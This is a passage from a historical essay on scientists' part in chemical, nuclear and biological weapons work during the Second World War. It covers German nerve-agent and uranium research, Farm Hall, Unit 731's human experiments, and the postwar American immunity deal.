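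Germany did not drop gas on British cities. When war came in 1939, several members of the group went to work for the government they had criticised. Bernal studied the effects of bombs and later helped plan the Normandy landings. Waddington worked for the air force on methods of hunting submarines. Maurice Wilkins, who had been involved with the group as a student, worked on radar and then on separating uranium for the atomic bomb. Haldane had joked in 1925 that most pacifists become "intensely patriotic" once a war begins. He was right about these scientists, although many of them had always opposed fascism as strongly as war, and by 1939 they could no longer oppose both in the same way.

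## German scientists under National Socialism: nerve agents and uranium

German scientists could not have formed anything like the Cambridge group. By 1937, when that group published its book on air raids, the National Socialist government had spent four years removing Jews and political opponents from the universities, and anyone who campaigned against rearmament risked being sent to a concentration camp.

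### The dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, the government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Officials used it to dismiss professors and other state employees who had a Jewish parent or grandparent, or whom they considered politically unreliable. The law at first exempted people who had served at the front or had held their posts since before the First World War.

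Haber was exempt, but he would have had to dismiss Jewish members of his staff. He resigned on 30 April, writing that he had always chosen his colleagues for their ability and character and not for their grandmothers. James Franck, who was also exempt, gave up his chair at Göttingen in public protest. Forty-two Göttingen lecturers responded with a statement likening his resignation to sabotage.

Haber's former institute soon returned to military work, including research on gas, under two chemists who belonged to the Nazi Party, Gerhart Jander from 1933 and Peter Adolf Thiessen from 1935. The army also built much larger facilities of its own. Florian Schmaltz (2017), in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany*, counts more than a thousand employees at three army centres. The largest was a testing ground at Raubkammer in northern Germany. The second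 largest, the Gas Protection Laboratory in Spandau, also looked for new poisons. The army set up outposts at universities such as Marburg, Würzburg and Greifswald, and enlisted several Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes.

Most of the German scientists who had opposed the previous war were now gone or vulnerable. Einstein was abroad and did not return. Born, who had refused gas work, lost his post and went to Britain. Staudinger had moved from Zurich to Freiburg in 1926, and the philosopher Martin Heidegger, then the university's rector, denounced him to the authorities for his wartime pacifism. The ministry made Staudinger submit a resignation, kept it as a threat for some months, and then let him stay, which left him with good reason to keep quiet.

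Haber and Franck had both worked on poison gas, and many younger exiles later worked on weapons for the Allies, so the exiles were not pacifists as a group. They did have a strong reason to refuse to work for Hitler, but nobody in Germany would have asked them to after 1933.

Most of those who remained had accepted the dismissals, and a few had wanted to go further than the law. Richard Kuhn, a biochemist at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Medical Research in Heidelberg, became its provisional head in 1934. According to Schmaltz's encyclopedia article *Kuhn, Richard*, he demanded that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society instruct a fellow director, the Nobel laureate Otto Meyerhof, to dismiss three Jewish researchers. Meyerhof was Jewish and had tried to protect his staff. The Society refused because it was not yet illegal to accept Jewish doctoral students. Kuhn never joined the Nazi Party, so party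 membership is a poor guide to who cooperated.

Scientists could still show some disapproval. The physicist Max von Laue published an admiring obituary of Haber in 1934. In January 1935 Max Planck, then president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, held a memorial meeting for Haber, although the education ministry had forbidden university staff to attend. Otto Hahn gave a speech there. None of the three lost his position, but honouring Haber was a much milder act than opposing weapons research would have been.

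### From insecticides to tabun and sarin

The first nerve agents came from industry. IG Farben, the company the large dye firms had formed by merging in 1925, employed the chemist Gerhard Schrader to look for new insecticides. He first made tabun on 23 December 1936 and found that it killed leaf lice very effectively. According to the popular account *Did Nazi scientist save Allies from Hitler's deadly gas*, he and a laboratory assistant discovered its effect on people the following month, when they breathed in some of the fumes, became short of breath, and were lucky to recover.

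A 1935 decree required German firms to report inventions of possible military value, and IG Farben told the army about tabun. According to Weapons and Warfare, Schrader demonstrated it in Berlin on dogs and monkeys, which died within twenty minutes, and the army commissioned him to continue. In 1938 he and his colleagues found sarin, which was even more poisonous. They formed its name from letters in Schrader's name and three others, including that of Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist and manager who later ran much of the company's gas production.

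Schrader discovered tabun while looking for insecticides. Sarin is harder to classify. Schmaltz places both discoveries in the company's pesticide research, but by 1938 the army knew what this family of compounds could do and was paying for more work on it. Schrader kept looking for insecticides, and his research also led to parathion, which farmers used for decades. He could have been doing pesticide and weapons research in the same week. To keep tabun from the army, he would have had to hide it from his employer and break the law.

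In September 1939 IG Farben decided to build a nerve agent plant at Dyhernfurth in Silesia, and the army ultimately paid for it. The plant began producing tabun in 1942. War History Online's *Why Wasn't Poison Gas Used in WW2* puts the German stock of all poisons at about 12,000 tons by the end of the war, but historians usually give roughly this figure for tabun alone. The IG Farben trial judgment, in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, cites estimates that the company's share of Germany's poison gas capacity rose from over 75 per cent for the plants planned by September 1939 to 90 per cent by December 1942.

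Prisoners from a subcamp of the Gross-Rosen concentration camp had to make tabun and fill shells with it at Dyhernfurth without adequate protection. Even German workers died in accidents there. One prisoner, Tadeusz Karol, testified that he had to enter the filling station without protective equipment to find out whether it was contaminated. He collapsed, and an injection saved his life. According to Schmaltz, rumours that scientists also ran planned nerve agent experiments on these prisoners remain unconfirmed.

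### Kuhn's laboratory and soman

Kuhn was one of the world's leading vitamin researchers. He won the 1938 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but a Nazi decree kept him from accepting it until after the war. He had studied under Haber's former colleague Richard Willstätter, who had to flee Germany in 1939 because he was Jewish.

Kuhn's institute began working with the army in 1938, when his assistant Christoph Grundmann investigated whether vitamin B6 could treat mustard gas wounds. The vitamin had no effect on the wounds. The following March Grundmann tried to sell a Swiss company a patent on making it. Kuhn thought this threatened his relations with the army and German industry, and denounced him to the Gestapo. The authorities arrested Grundmann and tried him in secret, but the case collapsed.

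In January 1941 the army set up a secret laboratory under Kuhn at the institute and took over a third of his chemistry department's academic staff. The laboratory used rooms left empty when Meyerhof fled the country in 1938. Most of the work was on tabun and sarin. Using methods from vitamin research, Kuhn's team established in 1943 that nerve agents act mainly by blocking an enzyme on which nerve signalling depends. This finding refuted a rival theory from the army's own medical scientists and gave the team a way to compare the toxicity of different compounds. In the spring of 1944 Kuhn and his doctoral student Konrad Henkel made soman, which was stronger than either of the earlier agents. Germany never produced soman on an industrial scale.

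Kuhn's institute explained how a weapon worked and then found a deadlier one, whereas Haber's had added little new chemistry to the gas war. Kuhn's laboratory had to change little to move from vitamin research to this work, because it already had the staff, the techniques and an interest in enzymes. The knowledge was just as useful for finding antidotes, which the team was also seeking.

In 1943 Kuhn asked the secretary-general of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society to help him obtain the brains of "young and healthy men", presumably for nerve agent research. The brains would most likely have come from executed prisoners. Nobody has established whether the institute received any.

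After the war, Kuhn told Allied investigators only part of what he had done. From July 1945 he continued chemical weapons research for them, although the Allies had banned military research in Germany. He turned down two offers to do this work in the United States, and later became vice-president of the Max Planck Society. The German Chemical Society did not stop awarding its Richard Kuhn Medal until 2005, citing his "unreflected research on poison gas" and his treatment of Jewish colleagues.

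### Experiments on soldiers and prisoners

Scientists at the army's Military Medical Academy in Berlin tested poisons on themselves, soldiers, officer cadets and convalescents. The soldiers were officially volunteers, but the army paid them between 5 and 100 Reichsmarks and their comrades may have put pressure on them. In one series in 1939, the pharmacologists Ludwig Lendle and Wolfgang Wirth put mustard gas on the arms of 23 cadets to test a powder for treating burns. The wounds took six to eight weeks to heal. The regime regulated experiments on animals. An interior ministry regulation of 1931 prohibited experiments on people without their consent, but Schmaltz reports that historians have found no sign that military researchers discussed it.

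Schmaltz has reconstructed four main groups of experiments on concentration camp prisoners, who had no choice about taking part. The numbers are uncertain because officials destroyed records and often gave orders only orally.

| Camp and date | Scientists in charge | Poison | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachsenhausen, October–December 1939 | Walter Sonntag and Hugo-Heinz Schmick, SS doctors | Mustard gas | 31 |
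| Natzweiler, from November 1942 | August Hirt, professor of anatomy at Strasbourg | Mustard gas | Total uncertain; three known by name died |
| Natzweiler, June–August 1944 | Otto Bickenbach, a physician at Strasbourg | Phosgene | 40; four died |
| Neuengamme, December 1944–January 1945 | Ludwig Werner Haase, a chemist at the state institute for water and air quality | Lewisite and nitrogen mustard | About 150 |

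In every case, the experimenters committed their crimes while researching treatment or protection for chemical warfare. The Sachsenhausen tests began after withdrawing Polish troops blew up a bridge with mustard gas mines, apparently by accident, and injured fourteen German soldiers. The SS doctors burned prisoners' arms, infected some of the wounds with bacteria, and found that the remedies did not work. Hirt tested vitamins, and Haase tested a method of making poisoned drinking water safe.

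Bickenbach tested whether a common drug for bladder infections could protect people from phosgene. He gave it to 32 prisoners and withheld it from eight, then sent them into a gas chamber in groups of four. He raised the dose of phosgene from one experiment to the next. Willy Herzberg, who survived, remembered other prisoners collapsing with foam at their mouths, and said breathing felt like having needles stuck into his lungs. Four men died after the last series: Zirko Rebstock, Adalbert Eckstein, Andreas Hodosy and Josef Reinhardt. All four were German Sinti, and Schmaltz concludes that the scientists chose the victims of the most dangerous test on racist grounds.

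As head of organic chemistry at the Reich Research Council, Kuhn had approved the money for these experiments. In a letter of August 1947 he defended them as pursuing "a high aim for the whole of humanity". Bickenbach probably learned something about the drug. Schmaltz accepts that the experiments produced new findings but says they were without doubt a medical war crime.

Army scientists later denied knowing about the camps. Wirth did so in 1947, but a report he wrote with Lendle, dated December 1939, mentions "cases treated at Sachsenhausen". In 1951 he admitted he had visited the camp and seen the injured prisoners. Schmaltz argues convincingly from the report that the army's experiments were linked to those of the SS, which some historians had doubted.

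The scientists share responsibility with the SS, since Bickenbach and Haase both came from outside it and took the initiative themselves. In February 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Haase wanted to make eight prisoners swallow harmful doses of eight different poisons, and the SS official in charge proposed using men under sentence of death. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, withdrew his permission because of the military situation. As far as Schmaltz knows, it was the first time Himmler had refused an experiment of this kind.

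### Why Germany did not use gas in battle

Germany entered the war with a large gas programme and later had a weapon that the Allies did not know existed. The government was murdering people with gas in the extermination camps. Its army nevertheless kept gas off the battlefield, and historians have offered several reasons:

- **Fear of retaliation.** Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told the Nuremberg tribunal in June 1946 that military leaders thought gas "utterly insane" because of Allied air superiority. His testimony is in the records of the Nuremberg Trials Project.
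- **A mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents.** Ambros claimed to have told Hitler this in May 1943.
- **Practical limits.** Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that many of the newest agents were not ready for use when the war began. Germany was then winning without gas, and later it ran short of raw materials.
- **Hitler's own experience.** British mustard gas had temporarily blinded him in October 1918.

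The last of these may have influenced him, but this is speculation, as the University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict* acknowledges. No known document shows such an influence, and he had no objection to killing civilians with gas.

Ambros's account comes from his own trial, in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*. At a conference Hitler called at his East Prussian headquarters on 15 May 1943, Ambros told him that for most types of gas, stocks and production did not cover even half of what the General Staff wanted. Hitler asked what the enemy had. When he heard that countries with petroleum could make more mustard gas, he replied that Germany at least had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said he had reason to think that tabun was known abroad, because chemists had published on it as early as 1902 and sarin appeared in patents. He added that if Germany used these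 gases, other countries would soon make far more of them.

A researcher named Dinan later searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. He also told HistoryNet that the patent was secret, as Ambros must have known. Dinan suspects that Speer brought Ambros along to help talk Hitler out of using tabun. This is possible, but Ambros may also have been thinking of related compounds, and as a defendant he had good reason to remember himself as the man who prevented gas warfare. The judges gave him some credit for it, but sentenced him to eight years in prison for his part in IG Farben's use of slave labour. Even by his own account, he did not object on moral grounds. In testimony reproduced on the website PHDN, his lawyer asked whether he had told those in favour of gas that he was against it, and he answered that he did not know any of them.

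Speer, like Ambros, named Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, all leading party figures, as the advocates of gas. Their agreement supports the claim, although Ambros was tried later and could have known what Speer had said. Speer also testified that he had cut off supplies to the nerve agent factories in November 1944, and that production had stopped by January. The Soviet army's advance into Silesia would have stopped it around then anyway. He said his "decisive reason" was that Germany should not commit international crimes that others would hold against it after defeat, but he had a motive to say so, since the tribunal was trying him for such crimes. According to War History Online, the generals pressed for sarin and Hitler refused. Speer's version is more plausible, since he dealt with these people and had little to gain by protecting the generals.

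The documents best support fear of retaliation and practical limits as reasons Germany did not use nerve agents. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* quotes a February 1943 note in which Winston Churchill told his chiefs of staff that if the Germans used gas on the Russians, Britain would respond by "drenching the German cities with gas". The Germans could not read this note, but Churchill had made much the same threat in a public broadcast in May 1942. The Allies could have carried it out without nerve agents, because they had plenty of mustard gas and, by the later years of the war, far more bombers than Germany. On practical limits, Speer cited a letter he had written to Hitler in October 1944, asking to stop gas production because the ingredients were needed elsewhere. These papers show that Germany had good reasons to hold back, but nobody has found a document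 that records Hitler's own reason.

### The uranium project

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in Berlin in December 1938. Lise Meitner had worked with them until that July, when she fled to avoid persecution as a Jew. She and her nephew Otto Frisch, also an exile, worked out what the experiment meant. The purge had therefore already driven one of the people who best understood fission out of Germany.

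In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a chemist at Hamburg, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote unprompted to the military authorities that fission might make possible an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. They added that the country that used it first would have an unsurpassable advantage. When war began in September, the army's ordnance office drafted physicists into a uranium project and took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics. The project's most prominent recruit was Werner Heisenberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for helping to create quantum mechanics.

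Heisenberg worked out the theory of a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. In December 1939 he reported to the army that ordinary uranium could produce energy in a reactor if physicists could slow the neutrons down. He added that uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could make an extraordinarily powerful explosive if they could separate it from the rest. In July 1940 his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker pointed out that a working reactor would create a new element that might also serve as an explosive.

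Most of the experiments were on reactors. The physicists chose heavy water to slow the neutrons, partly because they had wrongly concluded from a measurement in early 1941 that graphite would not work. The heavy water came from a plant in occupied Norway, and there was never enough of it. Harteck and others tried to separate uranium-235, but only on a laboratory scale.

The army reviewed the project in the winter of 1941–1942, concluded that the research would not affect the war, and handed it back to civilian control. According to German History in Documents and Images, the scientists told Speer in June 1942 that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources available. Germany then gave up the attempt at a bomb. The same source describes the project as scrapped, but reactor research continued until the spring of 1945, when Heisenberg's last experiment, in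 a cave at Haigerloch in southern Germany, fell short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The estimate the scientists gave Speer was reasonable. The United States took about three years from the summer of 1942 to build a bomb, with far more money, materials and people, and without its factories being bombed. So the scientists did not need to mislead Speer to discourage him. At Nuremberg he blamed the lack of progress on the best experts having "gone to America", and said Germany had been one or two years from success. This was much too optimistic, since no German reactor had ever worked.

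### Farm Hall and the claim of moral refusal

After the war, some of the physicists and their supporters suggested that the scientists had held back on purpose. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, calls this the most controversial part of Heisenberg's life. People still dispute whether Germany wanted a weapon at all, and whether the scientists tried to help or hinder the effort.

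The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the Allies held ten German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946 and secretly recorded their conversations. The scientists included Heisenberg, Hahn, Weizsäcker, Harteck, and Laue, who had taken no part in the uranium work. On 6 August they heard on the BBC that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

At first Heisenberg did not believe the news of the atomic bomb. The American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts* record Horst Korsching, one of the younger men, as saying that the Americans were evidently capable of cooperation on a tremendous scale. He said this would have been impossible in Germany, where each had called the other unimportant. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists would not have had "the moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. By this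 he meant the nerve to propose something so large and uncertain. Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because the physicists "didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe that, but was thankful they had not succeeded.

*Bomb Apologetics*, an article in *Physics Today*, treats the moral explanation as a self-serving story that the scientists made up after hearing the news. In a 1959 letter, Laue similarly recalled that the others had worked out an agreed version over meals, with Weizsäcker leading the discussion, and that he had heard no one mention an ethical point of view. Laue is a good witness because he had no uranium work to excuse, although he was writing fourteen years later.

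The physicist Klaus Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war, defends him. According to Gottstein, Heisenberg found that a bomb was possible in principle but would take too many years and too much industry to build during the war. Heisenberg did not, he says, calculate precisely how much uranium-235 it would need, and was relieved not to have to choose between obeying an order to build a bomb and risking his life by refusing. This claim is more careful than Weizsäcker's and fits the decision of 1942 well, but it does not show that Heisenberg refused to build a bomb.

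The two sides also argue over the calculations. On the evening of 6 August, Heisenberg told Hahn that he had never worked out the amount needed for a bomb, because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. He then gave a rough argument for a quantity in tons, which was far too much. About a week later, he gave the other prisoners a lecture with a broadly correct theory and a much smaller result. Some defenders think he could not have done this so fast unless he had understood the theory all along. Critics reply that he had never done the calculation before, and that a physicist of his ability could do it in a week once he knew that a bomb worked.

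The critics seem to have the stronger case. Heisenberg had no reason to give Hahn a bad argument in private, unless he suspected the microphones, and at Farm Hall he laughed at the idea that the British would use them. However, his mistake alone does not explain Germany's failure. An army report of February 1942 had put the amount needed for a bomb at between 10 and 100 kilograms, which was about right, and the army gave up the project anyway. Separating even that much would have taken an enormous industrial effort. That difficulty would account for Heisenberg's pessimism without any moral explanation, whether he knew the army's estimate or believed the larger figure.

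The transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, did not end the dispute, as Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* observes. The original recordings no longer exist. The listeners transcribed only what they thought important, and most of that survives only in English translation. The men were also talking on a very difficult evening of their captivity, about colleagues who had beaten them and a government that had just lost the war.

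### Heisenberg's visit to Bohr

One piece of evidence from before Hiroshima does favour Heisenberg. In the spring of 1941 Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist who had just escaped from Berlin, brought a message to the United States from Fritz Houtermans, a physicist still in Berlin. Houtermans warned that German scientists were working on a uranium bomb and urged the Americans to hurry. He added that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work as much as he could. This account of Heisenberg was second-hand, and Houtermans may have been generous about a colleague. Sending the warning was a clear and dangerous act of dissent, although Houtermans also did theoretical work on fission in a private laboratory in Berlin.

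That September Heisenberg travelled to Copenhagen, in occupied Denmark, to give a lecture, and spoke with Niels Bohr, his former mentor. Nobody else heard the conversation. Heisenberg later wrote that he had asked whether physicists had the right to work on uranium in wartime. He said he had hoped that physicists on both sides might advise their governments against building a bomb because it would require such a huge effort. By his account, Bohr was too shocked by the first hint that a bomb was possible to take in the rest.

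Bohr remembered it very differently. From 1957 onwards he drafted letters to Heisenberg that he never sent, and his family released them in 2002. In them he wrote that Heisenberg had seemed certain Germany would win, and had given him the firm impression that Germany, under Heisenberg's leadership, was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Bohr did not remember any proposal to hold back.

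Both men were writing many years later. Heisenberg had a reputation to restore, and Bohr was reacting with some anger to a book that had printed Heisenberg's version. They may both have been honest. Heisenberg had to speak vaguely because telling Bohr about a secret military project would have been treason, and Bohr had little reason to trust a visitor from the country that had occupied his own. But Heisenberg's version has a weakness that does not depend on anyone's memory. An agreement between physicists on both sides would have stopped the Allied work as well as the German, at a time when Germany controlled most of Europe. After he failed to get one, he went home and continued working on the uranium project until the end of the war.

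## Medical scientists and biological weapons: Unit 731 and the Allied programmes

The Japanese army doctor Shiro Ishii built his laboratories and prison together in occupied Manchuria, whereas the German scientists who tested poisons on prisoners took their victims from concentration camps that the SS had built for other purposes. The Japanese military police sent Ishii people to experiment on, and much of his research staff came from the medical faculties of Japan's leading universities.

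### From the Army Medical College to Pingfang

Ishii joined the army in 1920, after graduating in medicine from Kyoto Imperial University. In *The Imperial Japanese Medical Atrocities and Its Enduring Legacy*, Tsuchiya (2006) writes that Ishii began pressing his superiors for research on biological weapons in 1925. Governments concluded the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of these weapons, that year. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, Tsuneishi (2005) repeats a story that the ban convinced Ishii that Japan needed them.

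After a two-year tour of Europe and the United States, Ishii became a professor at the Army Medical College in Tokyo in 1930. Two years later he set up an Epidemic Prevention Laboratory there, which became the headquarters of his network. He wanted to raise the standing of army doctors. Tsuchiya adds that Ishii imagined a national system of medical research, better equipped than the universities and free to use human beings.

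Japan's seizure of Manchuria gave him a place to try this. In 1933 about ten military doctors, using false names, started experimenting on prisoners at Beiyinhe, a village near Harbin. Tsuneishi describes this as a study of whether such experiments were feasible and would produce useful results. Sixteen prisoners escaped the following year. The army then forced the residents of four villages to leave and built a much stronger complex at Pingfang, just outside Harbin. In 1936 the emperor approved the project as an official army unit, later known as Unit 731.

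The first researchers had all been soldiers. In the spring of 1938 eight assistant professors and instructors arrived from Kyoto Imperial University: three pathologists, two bacteriologists, two physiologists and a specialist in animal experiments. A second group followed within a year. It seems odd that a germ warfare unit recruited more pathologists and physiologists than bacteriologists. Tsuneishi attributes this to Ishii's need for people who could interpret the results of experiments on human beings.

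By the end of 1939 Ishii's network had 10,045 staff, nearly half of them in Tokyo and Pingfang and the rest mostly in sister units in Chinese cities. Many did useful protective work. Ishii had invented a portable water purifier, and his teams operated it for troops at the front, which won him friends among the generals. This work also gave Unit 731 its official name, the Epidemic Prevention and Water Supply Department.

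### What drew researchers in

Ishii could offer far more money than a university. Harris's *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* puts annual spending on biological warfare research at about $90 million in 1998 prices. University researchers who joined as civilian technicians received officer status. Support staff were also well paid, and one recalled earning more at eighteen or nineteen than his former schoolteachers. The Army Medical College also hired some professors at Tokyo and Kyoto part-time to do research in their own laboratories, so they did not have to move.

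Professors also recruited their students and junior colleagues, and Harris found that they encouraged the brightest to enlist. Hisato Yoshimura, a physiology lecturer at Kyoto, went to Unit 731 in 1938 because his head professor ordered him to, and stayed until 1945. A lecturer who refused such an order risked offending the professor who controlled his career.

The unit's main scientific attraction was access to human subjects. Recruiters gave lectures at the universities and, according to Harris, showed photographs and films of human experiments. If so, many recruits knew what they were joining. Ken Yuasa, an army doctor who later confessed to vivisecting prisoners in China, said he had known since medical school that a posting there might involve vivisection.

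Harris points out that Japanese medical schools had no formal ethics courses, but he acknowledges that most North American schools had none either, so this cannot explain much. He gives more weight to a nationalism that taught Japanese doctors to regard other Asians as inferior. *Bodies in the Service of the Japanese Empire* (2021) traces human experimentation at civilian medical schools in Manchuria to well before Unit 731. Some doctors also abused Japanese patients. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Human Experiments with Animal Blood Confirmed* reports findings by Takeshi Yoshinaka of Kyoto University that wartime medical schools in Japan injected patients with horse and cattle blood, and that a nine-year-old child was among those who died.

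Historians disagree about how responsible the army's leaders were. *Enabling abuse* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews, blames a lack of military or civilian oversight, which left medical officers free to do whatever research they thought served the nation. Harris argues that generals in Tokyo could hardly have approved such sums without knowing what the money was for. Both may be right, since the generals could have known about the experiments and paid for them without supervising them.

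Johnson (2021) observes that ethical standards in medicine were not well established before the war. That is true of written rules, but the doctors at Beiyinhe used false names, which they would not have needed for work they considered acceptable. Tsuneishi concludes that those involved knew the experiments were inhumane, and that the army created secret units to conduct them for this reason.

### The victims

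Most of the prisoners were Chinese, and the others included Koreans, Mongolians and Soviet citizens. The military police had arrested many of them as spies or members of the resistance. The staff called them *maruta*, or "logs", and identified them by number. Researchers infected them with plague, cholera, anthrax and other diseases, exposed them to frostbite and poison gas, tested weapons on them, and dissected some of them alive. Yoshimura's frostbite research included tests on a baby from the third day after birth. In August 1945, as the Soviet army advanced, the unit killed all the remaining prisoners.

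The usual estimate of at least 3,000 deaths at Unit 731 comes from the Soviet trial of 1949. It excludes victims before 1940 and those at other units. Kiyoshi Kawashima, a surgeon general who had run one of the unit's divisions, testified at the trial that the military police sent 400 to 600 people a year. That would make between about 2,200 and 3,300 over five and a half years, so 3,000 is plausible but towards the top of the range.

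Tsuneishi used American and Japanese records of specimens to document 850 deaths up to July 1943. He treats all of the dead as victims of experiments, though his list includes 30 suicides and 66 people from a plague epidemic in Changchun. The list omits deaths in field tests of bombs.

From 1940 to 1942 Ishii's units also spread disease among Chinese civilians. On 27 October 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the port of Ningbo. Two local researchers later listed all 106 dead by name. Tsuneishi calls this the deadliest of the attacks on cities in 1940 and 1941, but a military failure. Ishii reported the following February that starting an epidemic was harder than he had once thought. In the Zhejiang campaign of 1942, Japanese troops advanced into an area their own side had contaminated. A captured medic told the Americans that more than 10,000 troops fell ill and that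 he had seen figures showing over 1,700 dead.

The number of Chinese deaths is much less certain. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, says in *China Focus* (2026) that Japan's biological weapons killed more than 300,000 people in China. Harris cites estimates of several hundred thousand deaths from all the medical crimes together. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, warn that some Chinese studies overestimated the toll because they counted victims of natural epidemics. War and flight also spread cholera and plague, and after eighty years it may be impossible to separate those deaths from the ones the weapons caused. A total in the hundreds of thousands is therefore not well established, unlike the deaths at Ningbo.

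### Kawamura, Yokoyama and the silence of the profession

Rinya Kawamura, a pathologist at Niigata Medical College, is one of the few Japanese scientists known to have refused. In the mid-1930s he told students that the military had offered him more than ten times his department's research budget to carry out a "special experiment", and that he had turned it down as contrary to humanity. He warned them that they might one day face the same choice. The story appears in Suenaga's *生理学者横山正松と戦争（上）* ("The Physiologist Masamatsu Yokoyama and the War", 2009), which draws mainly on Yokoyama's writings and his family's memories.

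Suenaga does not know what the experiment was. Kawamura was the leading expert on scrub typhus, which then killed about half of its victims, so the experiment may have involved that disease. The refusal did not end his career. In 1937 he moved to a chair at Keio University and a senior post at the Kitasato Institute, a leading centre for bacteriology in Tokyo.

Yokoyama, one of the students who heard him, became an army doctor and later refused an order to experiment on a living person. Suenaga calls him a rare case but says there were a few others. Yokoyama survived and later taught physiology at Fukushima. His example weakens Yoshimura's defence, in a 1984 memoir, that nobody in those days could disobey a commander for reasons of conscience. Suenaga accepts that disobedience was difficult. But Kawamura was a civilian when the army approached him, and so were the professors who sent their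 juniors to Manchuria.

Harris writes that few, if any, professors questioned what their colleagues were doing. In May and June 1945 surgeons at Kyushu Imperial University killed eight captured American airmen in experimental operations. In Shusaku Endo's novel *The Sea and Poison*, which is based on the case, an intern refuses to take part, but according to Harris nobody protested in reality.

The lack of known protest shows that Ishii had little trouble finding staff and that no medical body tried to stop him, but not how many doctors privately disapproved or quietly declined. Open opposition was dangerous in Japan. One of Yokoyama's classmates, who ran an amateur theatre company, spent more than nine months in police cells as a suspected communist, though Suenaga says he was not one. Doctors also had reason to keep quiet after the war, because anyone who described refusing an invitation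 would have been accusing the colleagues who accepted. Kawamura's refusal is known only because a student remembered it.

### Porton Down and Camp Detrick

Britain and the United States also recruited leading bacteriologists. Paul Fildes, who had run a Medical Research Council unit in London, took charge of a small biological group at Porton Down in 1940. In 1942 and 1943 his team tested anthrax bombs on sheep on Gruinard, a Scottish island that stayed closed to the public until 1990. The group also prepared five million cattle cakes containing anthrax, for use against German livestock if Germany started biological warfare. Britain never used them. Before the war, Edward Mellanby, the head of the Medical Research Council, had been reluctant to involve the council in work meant to destroy life, but he did not stop Fildes.

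The American programme began in 1942 and was far larger. Ira Baldwin, a bacteriologist from the University of Wisconsin, became the first scientific director of Camp Detrick in Maryland, which had close to 4,000 staff at its peak. They studied anthrax and other diseases of people, animals and crops, and tested weapons on animals. Baldwin later recalled that he had thought over the invitation and decided that war itself was immoral and the method of killing made little difference. Conant had said much the same about gas. There is no record of an organised protest at Detrick. Theodor Rosebury, a bacteriologist who had worked there, warned the public about biological warfare after the war, in his 1949 book *Peace or Pestilence*.

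Fildes and Baldwin had no supply of prisoners for experiments, and neither Britain nor the United States used biological weapons in the war. Scientists in both countries were still willing to develop weapons that could have killed large numbers of civilians, and because the work was secret, they faced no public argument about it. The near absence of protest was therefore not unique to Japan, but what Ishii's doctors did to prisoners was on a different scale from anything in the Allied programmes.

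### Immunity in exchange for data

Ishii and most of his senior colleagues escaped to Japan in 1945 with much of their data. American investigators from Camp Detrick came to question them for scientific information, not evidence for a trial. In September Murray Sanders, the first of these investigators, asked General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, to promise the researchers immunity from prosecution.

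At that point the Americans had no proof of deadly experiments on humans. Ishii's group concealed them, and a Japanese intelligence chief told Masaji Kitano, who had commanded the unit for part of the war, to say nothing about them. In January 1947 the Soviet Union, which had captured some of the unit's members, asked to question Ishii and his researchers. American officials then investigated again and learned that the Japanese had obtained their results through these experiments.

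American officials now had to decide whether to keep their 1945 promise not to prosecute. American prosecutors at Nuremberg were then trying German doctors for experiments on prisoners. In August 1947 a committee of the State, War and Navy Departments nevertheless concluded that the value of the data would "far outweigh" that of a prosecution, and that the information should stay in intelligence channels. This decision is harder to excuse than the 1945 promise, because the committee knew about the experiments.

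Edwin Hill, the last of the Detrick investigators, reported that December that American laboratories could not have obtained such information "because of scruples attached to human experimentation". The information had cost 250,000 yen, which he called "a mere pittance". Hill had reason to praise the results of his own mission, so his report is weak evidence that the data were valuable. But it does show that he recognised a moral limit on American scientists' work and was still willing to use data obtained by violating it.

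Cranmer's *In judgment of Unit 731* (2023) argues instead, in a passage that Yang and Wang quote, that the United States held back from prosecution because it could not reproduce the clear legal framework it had used against the Nazis. The committee's own words in August 1947 were about the data, though lawyers may have had such doubts. The historian Barak Kushner also stresses the data in WBHM's *New details emerge about Japan's notorious WWII germ warfare program*, adding that the Americans did not want the Soviets to have them.

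The Kyushu case also counts against a purely legal explanation. In August 1948 an American military tribunal in Yokohama sentenced three of the university's doctors and two army officers to death for killing the airmen, and gave many others prison terms. The authorities reduced the sentences in 1950 and executed none of the condemned. American lawyers could therefore win convictions of Japanese doctors for lethal experiments. In this case the victims were American, and the surgeons had no weapons research to trade.

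### The trial at Khabarovsk

In December 1949 the Soviet Union tried twelve captured Japanese servicemen in Khabarovsk. They included the former commander of the Kwantung Army, which controlled Manchuria, and six army surgeons. The court sentenced them to between two and twenty-five years, but by 1956 all had gone home except one, who killed himself shortly before he was due to return.

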